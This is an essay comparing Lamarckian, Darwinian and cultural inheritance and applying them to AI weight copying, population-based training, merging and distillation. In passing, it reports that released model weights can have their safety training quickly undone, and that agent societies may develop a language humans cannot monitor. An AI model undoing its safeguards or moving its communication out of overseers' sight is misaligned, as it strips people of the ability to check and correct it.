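# Cultural Inheritance and the Evolution of AI: Lamarckian and Darwinian Models

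## Genes, learning and teaching as ways to pass on information

Inheritance, in the broad sense, is the passing of information from one generation to the next. Living things do it mainly through genes, which are stretches of DNA that parents copy into their offspring. Humans also do it through teaching, imitation and writing, so a person can know how to smelt iron without having discovered it or descending from anyone who did. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have added other routes, since a new AI system can start from files that an older one left behind. Most of the terms used to compare these routes come from two models of inheritance, named after the naturalists Charles Darwin and Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. The models differ on acquired traits, which an individual gains during its life through use, learning or experience. Descendants can inherit these traits in the Lamarckian model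 but not in the Darwinian one.

### The conditions for natural selection

Darwin's theory of evolution by natural selection, published in 1859, explains how a population can come to fit its surroundings without anyone designing the fit. Lewontin, a geneticist, reduced the argument to three principles in *The Units of Selection* (1970): individuals in a population differ (variation), some kinds of individual leave more offspring than others (differences in reproduction), and the fitness of parents and offspring is correlated (heredity). Fitness here means an individual's contribution to future generations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* compares this account with a 1978 version, in which offspring need only resemble their parents in the traits that vary.

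Darwin gave the example of a wolf population in which longer-legged animals run faster and catch more prey. Suppose that 10 wolves in 100 have long legs, that pups take after their parents, and that a long-legged wolf leaves three surviving pups for every two that a short-legged wolf leaves. If *p* is the share of long-legged wolves now, their share in the next generation is 3*p* / (3*p* + 2(1 − *p*)). It rises from 10 per cent to about 14, then to 20, and after ten generations it is above 85. The population changes because long-legged wolves leave more surviving pups, even though no individual wolf's legs have grown longer.

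The change stops if any of the conditions is missing. If all the wolves have the same legs, there are no differences to select among. If leg length doesn't affect the number of pups, the share of long-legged wolves stays at 10 per cent, apart from chance. And if pups' leg length is unrelated to their parents', the extra pups of long-legged wolves have the same mix of leg lengths as all the other pups, so the advantage disappears each generation.

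The three principles are not specific to genes. Lewontin pointed out that a population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents because of Mendelian genes, material in the cell outside the nucleus, or culture. The principles also don't require a struggle over scarce food. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use will still shift in proportion if one divides faster. This generality is why people can apply the theory to ideas, firms and software.

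It has also drawn criticism. A population can meet all three conditions without changing, for instance when selection holds several variants in balance. The philosopher Samir Okasha noticed a subtler gap, explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A trait may help its bearers reproduce and may on average pass to offspring, yet still not spread, because the parents with many offspring may not be the ones whose offspring resemble them. Scholars also disagree about how exact the copying must be. The biologist Richard Dawkins built his account on replicators, things that are copied, with genes as the standard case. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith replied that similarity between generations is enough. If he is right, a pupil who reproduces a lesson only roughly can still take part in an evolutionary process.

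### Lamarck, Darwin and Weismann

Lamarck offered a different explanation half a century before Darwin, in *Zoological Philosophy* (1809; 2000 translation). He argued that a lasting change in an animal's surroundings changes its needs, which lead to new actions that become habits. His first law was that an organ the animal uses often grows larger and stronger, while one it does not use weakens and eventually disappears. His second was that the young inherit these gains and losses, provided that both parents have acquired them. He thought giraffes' necks and front legs had lengthened over many generations because giraffes live where the ground is bare and must reach for leaves, and that moles have tiny eyes because they make little use of sight. Lamarck held that surroundings change an animal's body only by changing what the animal does. In his account, a useful modification therefore first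 develops in response to a need and is then inherited, whereas in the wolf example the useful difference was already present at birth.

Darwin accepted inherited effects of use and disuse alongside natural selection, though textbooks often set him against Lamarck on this point. He also grew more confident about these effects. In the first three editions of *On the Origin of Species*, he wrote that there could be "little" doubt that use enlarges certain parts in domestic animals, that disuse diminishes them, and that offspring inherit these changes. From the 1866 edition on, he wrote that there could be "no" doubt, as the comparison of editions at Darwin Online shows. Darwin also proposed a mechanism, pangenesis, in which every part of the body sheds minute particles that collect in the reproductive cells and carry that part's current state to the next generation.

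The German zoologist August Weismann separated the Darwinian model from the Lamarckian one. Weismann (1883), in *On Heredity*, divided an animal's cells into germ cells, which produce the next generation, and somatic cells, which form the rest of the body and die with it. The future germ cells separate at the very start of the egg's development in some insects and much later in vertebrates, but Weismann thought the timing unimportant as long as their hereditary substance stayed unchanged. A pianist's practice strengthens the muscles of the hands and the brain centres that coordinate them, all of which are made of somatic cells. For a child to inherit the skill, the change would have to reach the germ cells and take a form there that rebuilt the same muscles and brain centres, and Weismann knew of no force that could do this. Biologists later named the separation the Weismann barrier, according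 to the biographical article *August Friedrich Leopold Weismann (1834-1914)*. Single-celled organisms have no such barrier, because the whole parent divides in two.

Weismann also argued that selection must be able to produce complicated instincts without practice, because a queen bee makes only one nuptial flight and a caterpillar spins only one cocoon. He observed that musical talent in the Bach family peaked in the middle of the line, whereas it should have peaked at the end if each generation had inherited the effects of the previous one's practice. Weismann knew that these arguments did not prove that acquired traits are never inherited. In an 1888 lecture, he compared the problem to seeing a ship far out at sea, which may have a steam engine even if its sails are enough to explain its motion.

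In the same lecture, Weismann discussed injuries, which he held were his opponents' only direct evidence. Most of the cases proved unfounded when he investigated them. He found that tailless kittens in a Black Forest town almost certainly descended from a tomcat of the tailless Manx breed, owned by a clergyman's English wife. He also cut off the tails of mice for five generations. The mutilated parents produced 901 young, none with a shortened tail. The experiment became famous as the refutation of Lamarck, but it does not refute him, because Lamarck wrote about habits and effort, and removing a mouse's tail does not test the effects of disuse. Weismann's stronger argument was that changes in the body have no route to the germ cells.

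What people now call Darwinian evolution is narrower than Darwin's own theory. In the modern version, inherited variants spread by leaving more copies, and what an individual learns is not inherited. If a parent starts life with a level of skill *g* and adds an amount *l* by practice, its child starts near *g* in the Darwinian model, and near *g* + *l*, or at *g* plus some fraction of *l*, in the Lamarckian model. A population could have both Lamarckian inheritance and natural selection, because the first is a claim about where new heritable differences come from and the second is about which differences spread.

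Epigenetic inheritance passes on changes in gene activity that don't alter the DNA sequence. It is well studied in plants and invertebrates, but in mammals the germ line erases most of the chemical marks that would carry it, as *Epigenetic regulation in early embryogenesis* describes. *Mediators of maternal intergenerational epigenetic inheritance in mammals* (Belton and Kelsey, 2025) finds that nobody has established the mechanism in most reported cases. *Epigenetic–Genetic Coupling and Understanding the Molecular and Cellular Basis of Lamarckian Inheritance* (Lindley, Gorczynski and Steele, 2026) proposes a route from RNA back into the DNA of eggs and sperm, but this remains a hypothesis.

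### The Baldwin effect

Learning can influence heredity even where the Weismann barrier holds. In 1896, the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin described how learning changes which genes selection favours, although the learned content never enters the genes. This is called the Baldwin effect.

A hypothetical population of finches reaches an island where the only food is a seed inside a tough cone. No bird hatches knowing how to open one, but some can work it out and survive, so learning keeps the population alive. A young bird goes hungry while it learns, so a finch that hatches with a slightly better beak, or a stronger inclination to pry at cones, learns faster and raises more chicks. If opening a cone takes a skill of 10, and the first birds hatched with 4 and learned the other 6, their descendants may, after many generations, hatch with 8 and learn only 2.

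The Baldwin effect can look like Lamarckian inheritance of a practised skill to an observer who sees only the first finches and the last. An experiment could distinguish the two by comparing the chicks of two genetically identical finches, one that learned to open cones and one that was kept from ever trying, with the chicks raised apart from both. The learner's chicks would start ahead if inheritance were Lamarckian, but both sets would start equal under the Baldwin effect, because selection acts on *g* throughout and *l* is lost in every generation.

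Weismann came close to this idea in 1883. He argued that exercise can enlarge an organ only within limits set by the germ. When ducks in a farmyard all have to walk more and the strongest walkers do best, selection therefore acts on differences in the strength of their germs. Baldwin added the role of learning in keeping the population going and in determining which inborn differences matter. The effect occurs only if conditions stay stable for long enough and learning takes time or effort. If every finch can pick up the trick in a minute, an inborn head start gives almost no advantage, so selection has little to act on. Learning may then slow genetic change instead of guiding it, and researchers have produced both outcomes in simulations.

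### Teaching, imitation and cumulative culture

Cultural transmission is the passing of information between individuals by imitation, teaching, speech, writing or other records. It bypasses the Weismann barrier because it does not involve the germ cells. A pianist's child who plays well, for example, has usually had lessons. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, who worked out much of the mathematics of cultural transmission in the 1970s and early 1980s, distinguished three routes.

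Vertical transmission, from parents to children, follows the same path as genes. A child picks up its first language this way, and each step in the spread of a new variant takes a generation. Horizontal transmission is between peers. Slang can spread through a school in a term, without any births or deaths. Oblique transmission comes from unrelated elders, such as a teacher or a master in a trade, and it lets one person teach far more people than any parent has children. A teacher with a new class of 30 every year reaches 900 pupils in three decades. External records, which store information outside genes and brains, extend oblique transmission further, because a reader can learn from an author who died centuries ago.

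Horizontal and oblique transmission let people pass on ideas and habits without having children. A monk with no descendants can found a school of thought, and a habit can spread even if the people who take it up have fewer children. Lewontin's conditions may still hold, since ideas vary, pupils resemble teachers, and some ideas are adopted more often than others. But new variants can be deliberate. A cook who thinks a sauce is too thin can change the recipe and teach the new version the same evening. Many writers call culture Lamarckian because it combines such guided variation, in which learning or reasoning towards a goal produces new variants, with the passing on of what people have learned, though others dispute the term.

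Culture is cumulative when each generation adds to the knowledge it inherits from earlier ones. Some culture is not cumulative. For example, a group of animals may copy a feeding habit for a century without improving it, and any one of them might have discovered it alone. Calculus is an example of cumulative culture. Newton and Leibniz took years to develop it from other people's work, and a school pupil can now learn it in months, though no pupil would work it out unaided.

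Growth of this kind depends on forgetting as much as on discovery. Suppose a community discovers *d* new techniques in each generation and loses a fraction *f* of its existing ones. Its stock of techniques, *K*, becomes (1 − *f*)*K* + *d*, and it stops growing when *K* reaches *d*/*f*. With ten discoveries per generation and a loss of one technique in ten, the ceiling is 100. If the loss falls to one in a hundred, the ceiling rises to 1,000, even though the rate of discovery is the same. This calculation is only a rough guide, because real knowledge does not come in equal, independent pieces and old techniques help people find new ones. But it shows why writing, which reduces the loss, matters so much.

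### What one AI system can hand to another

Most current AI systems are built around a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour developers set by training it on examples. A successor model is a later model that receives something from an earlier one.

- Weights are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts and that fix how it behaves.
- Training data are the texts, images, programs and other examples on which developers train a network, and they may include material that earlier models produced.
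- Program code is the set of written instructions that builds, trains and runs the network and connects it to tools such as a web browser.
- Written notes are texts that a system stores during its work, for instance a record of what it has tried, which the same system or another can read later.
- Skills, in the sense in which developers of AI agents use the word, are saved instructions or short programs for a particular kind of task, which an agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps) can load when it needs them.

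An AI system's learning can be passed on through copied weights, distillation, or notes and skills. A copy of the weights is exact and keeps everything that training put into them, but it works only in a network of the same design. To move abilities into a different design, developers can use distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. This passes on behaviour through data and usually loses some of that behaviour. Notes and skills are more portable because any model or person able to read them can use them, and people can also correct them.

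The weights of most models stay fixed in ordinary use, so what a model works out in a conversation is lost unless someone, or the system itself, saves it as a note or skill or adds it to later training data. Saved notes and skills can reach other systems within seconds, while new weights may take months to train. Writers disagree about which of these, if any, to compare with genes. An AI system's ancestry is also more mixed than an animal's, since a successor may take its starting weights from one model, its training data from several others and its notes from agents still running alongside it.

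## The view that writing has taken over from genes

Several scientists and philosophers argue that the external record is now the main form of human inheritance. Genes still build each new person, but in their view, most of what changes from one generation to the next, and most of what separates people today from their ancestors of 10,000 years ago, is in books and other records. The physicist Stephen Hawking gave a well-known version of this argument that included numerical estimates.

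### Hawking's lecture

In *Life in the Universe*, Hawking (1996) defined life as an ordered system that can sustain and reproduce itself. Such a system usually has instructions and a mechanism for carrying them out, which in biology are the genes and the metabolism. Neither has to be biological. Hawking counted computer viruses as living, although they consist only of instructions and rely on the computers they infect to carry them out. Because he defined life by its instructions rather than its material, he could compare DNA and books on the same scale.

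Hawking measured information in bits, each of which is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Human DNA is a sequence of about three billion chemical units, but much of it is redundant or inactive, so Hawking put the useful information at about 100 million bits. A paperback novel might contain two million bits, so a person's genes hold as much useful information as 50 paperbacks. A major national library can hold about five million books, or ten trillion bits. By this count, people hand down 100,000 times as much information in books as in DNA.

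Hawking then compared how fast information changes in DNA and in books. Humans took several million years to evolve from apes, and in that time the useful information in their DNA probably changed by only a few million bits, or about one bit a year. By contrast, publishers were releasing about 50,000 new books in English every year, containing about 100 billion bits. Hawking called most of this "garbage", but he thought useful information could still build up millions or even billions of times faster in books than in DNA.

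On this basis, Hawking divided the history of life into three phases. In the first, the Darwinian phase, which lasted about three and a half billion years, natural selection acted on random mutations and eventually produced beings with language. In the second, the external transmission phase, which covers roughly the last ten thousand years, human DNA has hardly changed while the stored record has grown enormously. Some people would reserve the word "evolution" for genes, but Hawking thought this too narrow. He argued that people may be no stronger or inherently cleverer than their cave-dwelling ancestors, but they have the knowledge accumulated since.

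The third phase, self-design, grows out of a mismatch between the first two. Knowledge now accumulates over 50 years or less, while brains evolve over hundreds of thousands of years. People therefore have nuclear weapons but still have the aggressive instincts of cave dwellers. Hawking expected them to start editing their own DNA, first to repair single-gene diseases such as cystic fibrosis and later to change intelligence and aggression, even where laws forbade it.

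Hawking introduced machines in the lecture when he discussed space travel. Living bodies don't last long enough to travel between stars, so he thought it would be easier to send machines that could mine a new planet for the material to build more machines. They would be a new form of life and could eventually replace DNA-based life, just as DNA may have replaced something earlier. If they could also redesign themselves, external transmission would have been a short interlude between Darwinian evolution and self-design. Hawking did not explain how machines would gain this ability, and he presented the talk as speculation. His figures support the step from Darwinian evolution to external transmission but have no bearing on the step to self-design.

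### Inheritance outside the body

The idea was several decades old by then. In the 1940s, the theoretical biologist and demographer Alfred Lotka had introduced the terms "endosomatic" for organs inside the body, such as eyes, and "exosomatic" for those outside it, such as telescopes. In *The Future of Man*, a series of BBC lectures from 1959, the biologist Peter Medawar described a second, non-genetic system of heredity that depends on the brain. He admitted that people already knew, without biologists telling them, that they have brains and can influence posterity by means other than genes. He thought a biologist should instead help explain how the system arose. In a later essay, Medawar wrote that the main difference between the two kinds of organ is how their instructions are passed on. The instructions for making a kidney are in the genes, while those for making a tool pass from person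 to person by other channels, which he considered more important to human biological success than anything in DNA.

In *Objective Knowledge* (1972), the philosopher Karl Popper imagined a catastrophe that destroys all machines and tools, along with everyone's memory of how to make and use them, but spares the libraries and people's ability to learn from them. He thought that civilisation could recover after much suffering, but that recovery would take many millennia if the catastrophe destroyed the libraries too. People have the same genes and the same capacity to learn in both cases, so the difference must come from the books. Popper concluded that knowledge exists objectively, outside any particular mind.

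This is a better argument than a count of bits because it is based on what people could do without the record, not on the record's size. But Popper assumed in the first case that people could still read, and without that ability the libraries would be useless. This happened with Egyptian hieroglyphs. The last people who could read them died in late antiquity, and the inscriptions stayed on the temple walls for some 1,400 years before scholars deciphered them in the 1820s.

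The astronomer Carl Sagan described the same material as a sequence in *Cosmos* (1980). Brains evolved when genes could no longer store everything an animal needed to know, and people began to keep information in libraries when brains could no longer hold everything people needed to know. Sagan estimated that human DNA holds about five billion bits, the brain about 100 trillion, and the words in the great libraries about 100 trillion, with perhaps ten times as much in pictures.

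Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, extended the sequence to machines in *Mind Children* (1988), eight years before Hawking's lecture. He borrowed an idea from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had proposed that the first living things were clay crystals and that the organic molecules they came to use eventually took over heredity. Moravec thought culture was about to take over from DNA in the same way. Culture still needs human bodies to carry it, but once intelligent machines can maintain and reproduce themselves, it could pass directly from one generation of machines to the next. This partly fills the gap in Hawking's third phase by identifying what the machines would inherit. Soon after *Mind Children*, Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin made the comparison with Lamarck explicit.

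### Testing the arithmetic

Hawking's multiplication is correct, but some of his inputs are questionable. Each unit of DNA is one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to specify, so three billion units make six billion bits. Hawking counted about a sixtieth of this as useful, which is close to the share of human DNA that codes for proteins. But other stretches matter too, because they control when genes are active. If a tenth of the DNA were useful, the total would be 600 million bits, and the library would hold about 17,000 times as much information rather than 100,000 times. Sagan counted the whole genome and still found that libraries held some 20,000 times as much in words alone.

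A second problem is that Hawking removed the redundancy from DNA but not from books. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that printed English carries only about one bit per letter, because a reader can guess most letters from the ones before. A novel of 400,000 letters would then contain about 400,000 bits, a fifth of Hawking's figure. Books also repeat one another. But Hawking's conclusion about quantity still holds, because no plausible correction would reduce the library's five million volumes to the equivalent of 50 of his paperbacks, the amount of information in the genes.

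The comparison of rates is rougher. New books add 100 billion bits a year, while genes add one, and Hawking cut this ratio to billions or millions to allow for garbage in the books. This implies that between one bit in 100 and one in 100,000 is useful, but he gave no reason for either figure. He was also wrong that biological evolution had not detectably changed human DNA in ten thousand years. Since people began to keep dairy animals, for example, gene variants that let adults digest milk have spread through several populations. In that case a cultural practice determined which genes selection favoured, so cultural and genetic inheritance acted together.

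Even perfect figures would show only how many bits it takes to specify the information, not how much it matters. A page of random letters contains more bits than a page of a chemistry textbook because its letters are harder to predict. The advice to boil drinking water takes fewer than 200 bits and has saved a great many lives. The information in genes and books also serves different functions. By Hawking's own definition, a library resembles a computer virus because it has instructions but no metabolism, and it depends on readers whose brains develop under the control of genes. Writing has therefore taken over from genes as the main source of change in what people can do, but it has not replaced them.

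Hawking himself identified a further limit, which is that the written record can grow well beyond what any one person can use. Someone who read a book a day would need about 15,000 years to get through a national library. At 50,000 new titles a year, publishers would add 137 books for every one the reader finished. People respond by specialising, and Hawking expected this to become a major limitation because no one can master more than a small part of what humanity knows.

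### Whether language models remove the reader's limit

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on a large body of text, mainly by having it predict the next word. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) note in *Machine Culture* that some models were trained on hundreds of billions of words. At 80,000 words a book, 400 billion words come to five million books, the size of Hawking's library. Training covers in months what a person would need 15,000 years to read. It also spans languages and disciplines that separate specialists, and Brinkmann and colleagues expect this to produce combinations of ideas that no person would have reached.

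The model, however, keeps only a summary of the text it was trained on. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares this summary to a compressed image file that has lost some of the original's detail. Training rewards a model for being right on average, so it tends to be most accurate about what is common in its data and least accurate about what is rare or new. A library does not have this bias. Gregor Mendel's 1866 paper on heredity in peas had little influence for 34 years, but it stayed on library shelves until other botanists had reason to look for it. A statistical summary of what biologists were writing in 1890 would have given Mendel's paper almost no weight.

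A model can find and condense a thousand papers in minutes, but people still have to do much of the work of checking whether its answer is right. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) treats models as reliable transmitters to the extent that they pass on what people have already reasoned through correctly. Easy answers could weaken the incentive to learn, which would leave fewer people able to check them.

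### Models as cultural technologies

Writing in *Science*, the political scientist Farrell, the psychologist Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans grouped large models with writing, print, libraries and internet search as cultural technologies, which let people use information that others have gathered. The models are also social technologies, like markets and bureaucracies, because they condense what huge numbers of people know into a form that others can act on. A market price, for example, condenses information about sellers' costs and buyers' wants. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is in effect drawing on thousands of earlier applicants.

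Farrell and colleagues argued that large models only sample from patterns in what people have produced, and that more data and computing power would not change this. On this account, it is a mistake to see the models as intelligent agents. An agent perceives a changing world and acts on it, revises its beliefs in light of evidence, and forms new goals. Cultural technologies depend on people who find things out, since imitation is pointless if nobody innovates. The group accepted that an artificial system could in principle have an agent's abilities, but in March 2025 they judged all existing systems to be very far from having them.

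Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, wrote more bluntly that worrying about language models growing into uncontrollable intelligences makes about as much sense as having nightmares about card catalogues running wild. He drew on the historian Jacques Barzun, who distinguished intelligence, which belongs to individuals and dies with them, from intellect, the intelligence a community has stored. The alphabet is an example of intellect, since millions of people who could never have invented it have learned it. Shalizi thinks models provide stored intellect but no live intelligence. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as social technology*, repeated that it is a "category error" to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

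If this view is right, language models belong entirely to Hawking's second phase. They would be the latest and most convenient form of the external record, and anything new in that record would still have to come from people.

Brinkmann and colleagues also start from culture but give machines a larger part in it. They define machine culture as culture that machines mediate or generate, and they argue that machines now affect all three processes by which culture evolves. In transmission, a chatbot stores knowledge, as a book does, and can explain it and answer questions, as a teacher does. In selection, recommendation systems influence what people see and whom they learn from, while people choose which machines and which outputs to keep. In variation, machines produce things that no person had thought of.

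Their best evidence for new variation comes from the board game Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that it calculated a human player had a one in 10,000 chance of making. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and reached a superhuman standard after playing itself 4.9 million times in three days. The quality of professional players' decisions had hardly changed between 1950 and 2016, but it rose sharply after AlphaGo appeared. Players copied what the program had added to the record and also built on it, developing moves unlike both its own and those of earlier professionals.

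Brinkmann and colleagues contrasted AlphaGo with language models, which in 2023 mainly reproduced human culture. But a purely human record is already becoming hard to find. *Human--LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (2026) describes how models train on human writing while human language adapts to the models' output.

### The case for seeing models as agents

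In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) accept much of the sceptics' criticism. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They agree that a system trained only to imitate people is unlikely to go far beyond them, and that without contact with the world it will repeat existing human knowledge, including its errors. For example, a system trained on the thought of 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in religious terms. People got past such ideas by testing them against the world, and Silver and Sutton propose that AI systems should do the same, learning mostly from the results of their own actions.

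Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, which earned a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks each step. The human proofs came from the external record but made up only about a thousandth of what it learned from. Silver and Sutton also cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose language models developed problem-solving strategies when training rewarded them for success without showing them how to achieve it.

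The dispute therefore depends on feedback. In *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, Farrell traces the sceptical view to the claim that language models have no direct loop between contact with reality and what they learn, which is why children do better at discovering new causes. This objection is good against a model that only predicts text, but much weaker against one also trained on the results of its own attempts, at least in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Such a system can discover things as well as pass them on, so the comparison with a card catalogue no longer fits. The objection remains stronger where human opinion is the only test or where results take years to arrive.

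Farrell also describes a view that doesn't require choosing whether a chatbot is a library or an agent. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds regard a chatbot as playing a role, with its training text supplying the possible characters. A person playing 20 questions picks an object at the start, whereas the model keeps many objects open and settles on one that fits its earlier answers. There is no fixed character behind the roles, but a system that plays an agent while connected to real tools will still do things in the world.

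Evans, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, has since given agents a much larger role. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) still describe language models as a product of accumulated human culture, which training has turned into something that can compute. But they add that agents built on these models can now copy themselves, divide a task among the copies and recombine the results. They expect growth in intelligence to come from large societies of people and agents, not from one enormous mind. AI systems in such a society would read and write the external record as well as being part of it.

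Experiments with groups of language-model agents have produced small versions of this. *TerraLingua* (2026) reports that agents in simulated societies extended one another's creations into long lineages and set up institutions, but only when the population could sustain itself, no agent had too much to keep track of, and the creations remained available as a shared memory. Otherwise the societies collapsed or stopped building on earlier work. *GlossoGen* (2026) found that only sufficiently strong models could develop a language among themselves, but weaker models could then learn it, much as people learn an alphabet they could not have invented. People might be unable to monitor such a language, in which case part of the external record would have no human readers.

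## The view that AI systems inherit what they learn

Unlike a library, which only stores what people have learned, a neural network learns, and its developers can copy the weights that learning has changed. Several writers therefore conclude that AI changes in a Lamarckian way. A network that starts with a trained network's weights has the older network's abilities before it processes any examples, whereas a wolf pup has to learn to hunt even if its mother was a good hunter.

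### An editable genome

Farmer and Belin, a physicist and a lawyer, set out this view in *Artificial Life* (1990; published as a book chapter in 1991), long before there were large language models. They predicted that within fifty to a hundred years people would design organisms that could reproduce and evolve beyond their original form. Some might be made of silicon or exist only as patterns in a computer, and others might be made of the same materials as existing life.

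Their argument began with culture, which they called Lamarckian. They thought it changes so much faster than bodies because people pass on what they have learned and deliberately design new ideas. But culture depends on brains, which have hardly changed and can absorb only a limited amount of what it produces. Artificial organisms could remove that limit because a computer could read and modify their "genome", the stored description from which new ones are built. Lamarckian change would then extend from culture to the organisms' make-up.

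Farmer and Belin added that none of this would happen automatically. In their version of the giraffe story, the giraffe realises that longer necks would be useful and genetically engineers its offspring to have them. Stretching its own neck has no effect on the next generation. They expected people to do the engineering at first, for commercial reasons, much as people already improve cars by altering the blueprints. The products could later take control of the genome as they became more intelligent.

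The giraffe in this example designs its calf, which may have a neck unlike any the parent ever had. The example therefore illustrates guided variation better than the inheritance of acquired traits. Designing offspring also requires knowing what a given change to a genome will do, and Farmer and Belin thought the main obstacle to engineering carbon-based organisms was that nobody could predict this.

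Neural networks avoid this obstacle. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, described what a large network learns as a trillion numbers and added that "nobody quite knows how they work". Anyone with the file can still copy those numbers, so an ability can pass to a new system without anyone understanding it. This copying is closer to Lamarck's idea than the giraffe that edits its offspring.

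### Copying weights and training further

A developer who wants a model for legal work can take the weights of a general model and continue training them on contracts and judgments. The legal model then starts with all of the general model's skill plus whatever the further training added. Lamarck never proposed inheritance this complete, since he thought giraffes' necks had lengthened only over many generations.

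A copy of a model includes the parent's faults as well as its abilities, and the new owner cannot select only the good parts. The inherited abilities don't always last, because further training can overwrite them, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Anyone who has the file can train the model further. Developers usually train a model to avoid harmful answers after it has learned from raw text, and Hinton warned that once a company releases the weights, other people can very quickly undo that training.

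Copying can also be part of the training itself. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) trained between 10 and 80 networks at once at the AI company DeepMind. Each network learned in the usual way, by small adjustments to its weights, but the networks had different settings, such as the size of those adjustments. At intervals, a program ranked the networks by their recent scores. In one version, it replaced the weights and settings of each network in the bottom 20 per cent with those of a random network from the top 20 per cent. The program then multiplied each copied setting by either 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, and training continued from the copied weights.

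A toy problem in the paper shows why copying helps. The score is 1.2 minus the squares of two errors, which both start at 0.9. One learner can reduce only the first error and the other only the second. Working alone, each removed one error and got stuck at about 0.4, because the other error still subtracted 0.81. With copying, the weaker learner copied the better one's position every four steps and slightly changed its direction of improvement. The pair then reached the best possible solution, and most of the gain came from the copying.

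The method also worked on harder problems. Jaderberg and colleagues compared it with populations of the same size that had randomly chosen settings and did no copying. On 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D game worlds, copying raised the best network's average from 93 to 106 per cent of human performance. The average rose from 147 to 181 per cent on four Atari games, but only from 36 to 39 per cent on tasks from the strategy game StarCraft II. Part of the benefit came when one network happened to find something useful while exploring, because the others soon copied its weights and did not have to find it themselves.

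Jaderberg and colleagues also tested which part of the copying mattered. Copying only the weights helped somewhat, but copying both weights and settings worked best. Networks that did not receive copied weights kept their own and went on learning, whereas in a Darwinian version every new network would have to start learning from scratch. The test therefore does not cleanly compare Lamarckian with Darwinian inheritance.

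Population-based training is both Lamarckian and Darwinian. It is Lamarckian because the networks inherit learned weights, and Darwinian because the changes to their settings are random and the better performers leave more copies. Jaderberg and colleagues listed "Lamarckian evolutionary algorithms" among similar earlier methods. A program selects which networks to copy, using a rule and a score chosen by people.

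### Pooling what many copies learn

In population-based training, a network that copies another loses whatever it had learned itself. Developers can avoid this by averaging the networks' weights, which is called merging. Suppose that *n* copies of a network start with the same weights, *w*, and each processes different data. Each copy computes a change to the weights, Δ, and all of them then move to *w* + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)/*n*. The copies are identical again, and each now reflects data that only the others processed.

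Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, argued that this gives digital systems a large advantage over people. Thousands of identical copies can learn from thousands of different datasets and share the results by averaging. People can't do this because every brain is wired differently and learns to use the peculiarities of its own neurons, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's brain. Hinton calls this kind of knowledge mortal, since it is lost when the hardware dies. A digital network's weights can be stored and run on new computers, even after every computer that once ran them is gone.

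In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimated that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits each time they average. A page of notes called *Geoffrey Hinton* records his estimate for speech as at most a few hundred bits per sentence. At 300 bits a sentence, a trillion bits would take more than three billion sentences, or over 500 years of speaking one sentence every five seconds, day and night. In the abstract for the University of Bristol's 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton said that copies are "millions of times" more efficient than people at sharing information. He gave this as one reason why large chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person.

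These figures have the same weakness as Hawking's count of bits in books, because they measure the size of the message and not how much anyone learns from it. Many of the trillion numbers may hardly change in a given exchange. If only one copy in 1,000 has trained on a particular fact, averaging also shrinks the change that would store it to a thousandth of its size, so the network may need to train on the fact many times to retain it.

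Averaging also works best when the copies are still very similar. Two networks trained separately from random starting weights may use the same connection for unrelated purposes, so the average of the two values may be useless for both. In the interview Sana published as *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton described copies that start with the same weights, do "a tiny bit of learning" and then share again. Developers sometimes merge models that have trained separately for longer, if they descend from the same parent, and choose how much each one contributes. But some of what each model learned may be lost.

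Hardware that allows exact copying uses more energy. In his last years at Google, Hinton tried to design analogue hardware that could run large language models on about 30 watts, roughly what he estimated a brain uses, instead of about a megawatt. Each machine would have been slightly different and would have learned to use its own quirks, so its knowledge would have been lost with the machine, as a person's is lost at death. He never got it to work, and the attempt made him appreciate digital computing more.

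### Learning from another model's outputs

Hinton compares human speech to distillation. A speaker produces a sentence, and the listener's brain adjusts its connections so that the listener might have said the same thing. In distillation between neural networks, a student model learns from a teacher model. Given a photograph of a wolf, the teacher might assign a probability of 70 per cent to "wolf", 28 per cent to "dog" and 2 per cent to "cat". A student trained to match all three probabilities learns that wolves look more like dogs than like cats, which it would not learn from the correct answer alone.

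The student receives only the behaviour that the chosen examples bring out, so if none of them involves chemistry, the teacher's knowledge of chemistry may not pass on. The student's developer chooses the examples, sometimes against the wishes of the company that built the teacher. *Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) mentions distillation as a way of making counterfeits, which AI companies try to prevent. No animal can acquire a stranger's abilities in this way without the stranger's cooperation or even knowledge.

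Training on text that models have written is a looser form of the same process. A developer might have an older model write a million solutions to mathematics problems, discard those with wrong answers and train a new model on the rest. Much of AlphaProof's training worked this way. Because the developer or a checking program filters the solutions, the new model can outperform the old one. But developers also collect model-written text unintentionally from web pages, and the quality of models can fall if they learn from one another's unfiltered text for many generations.

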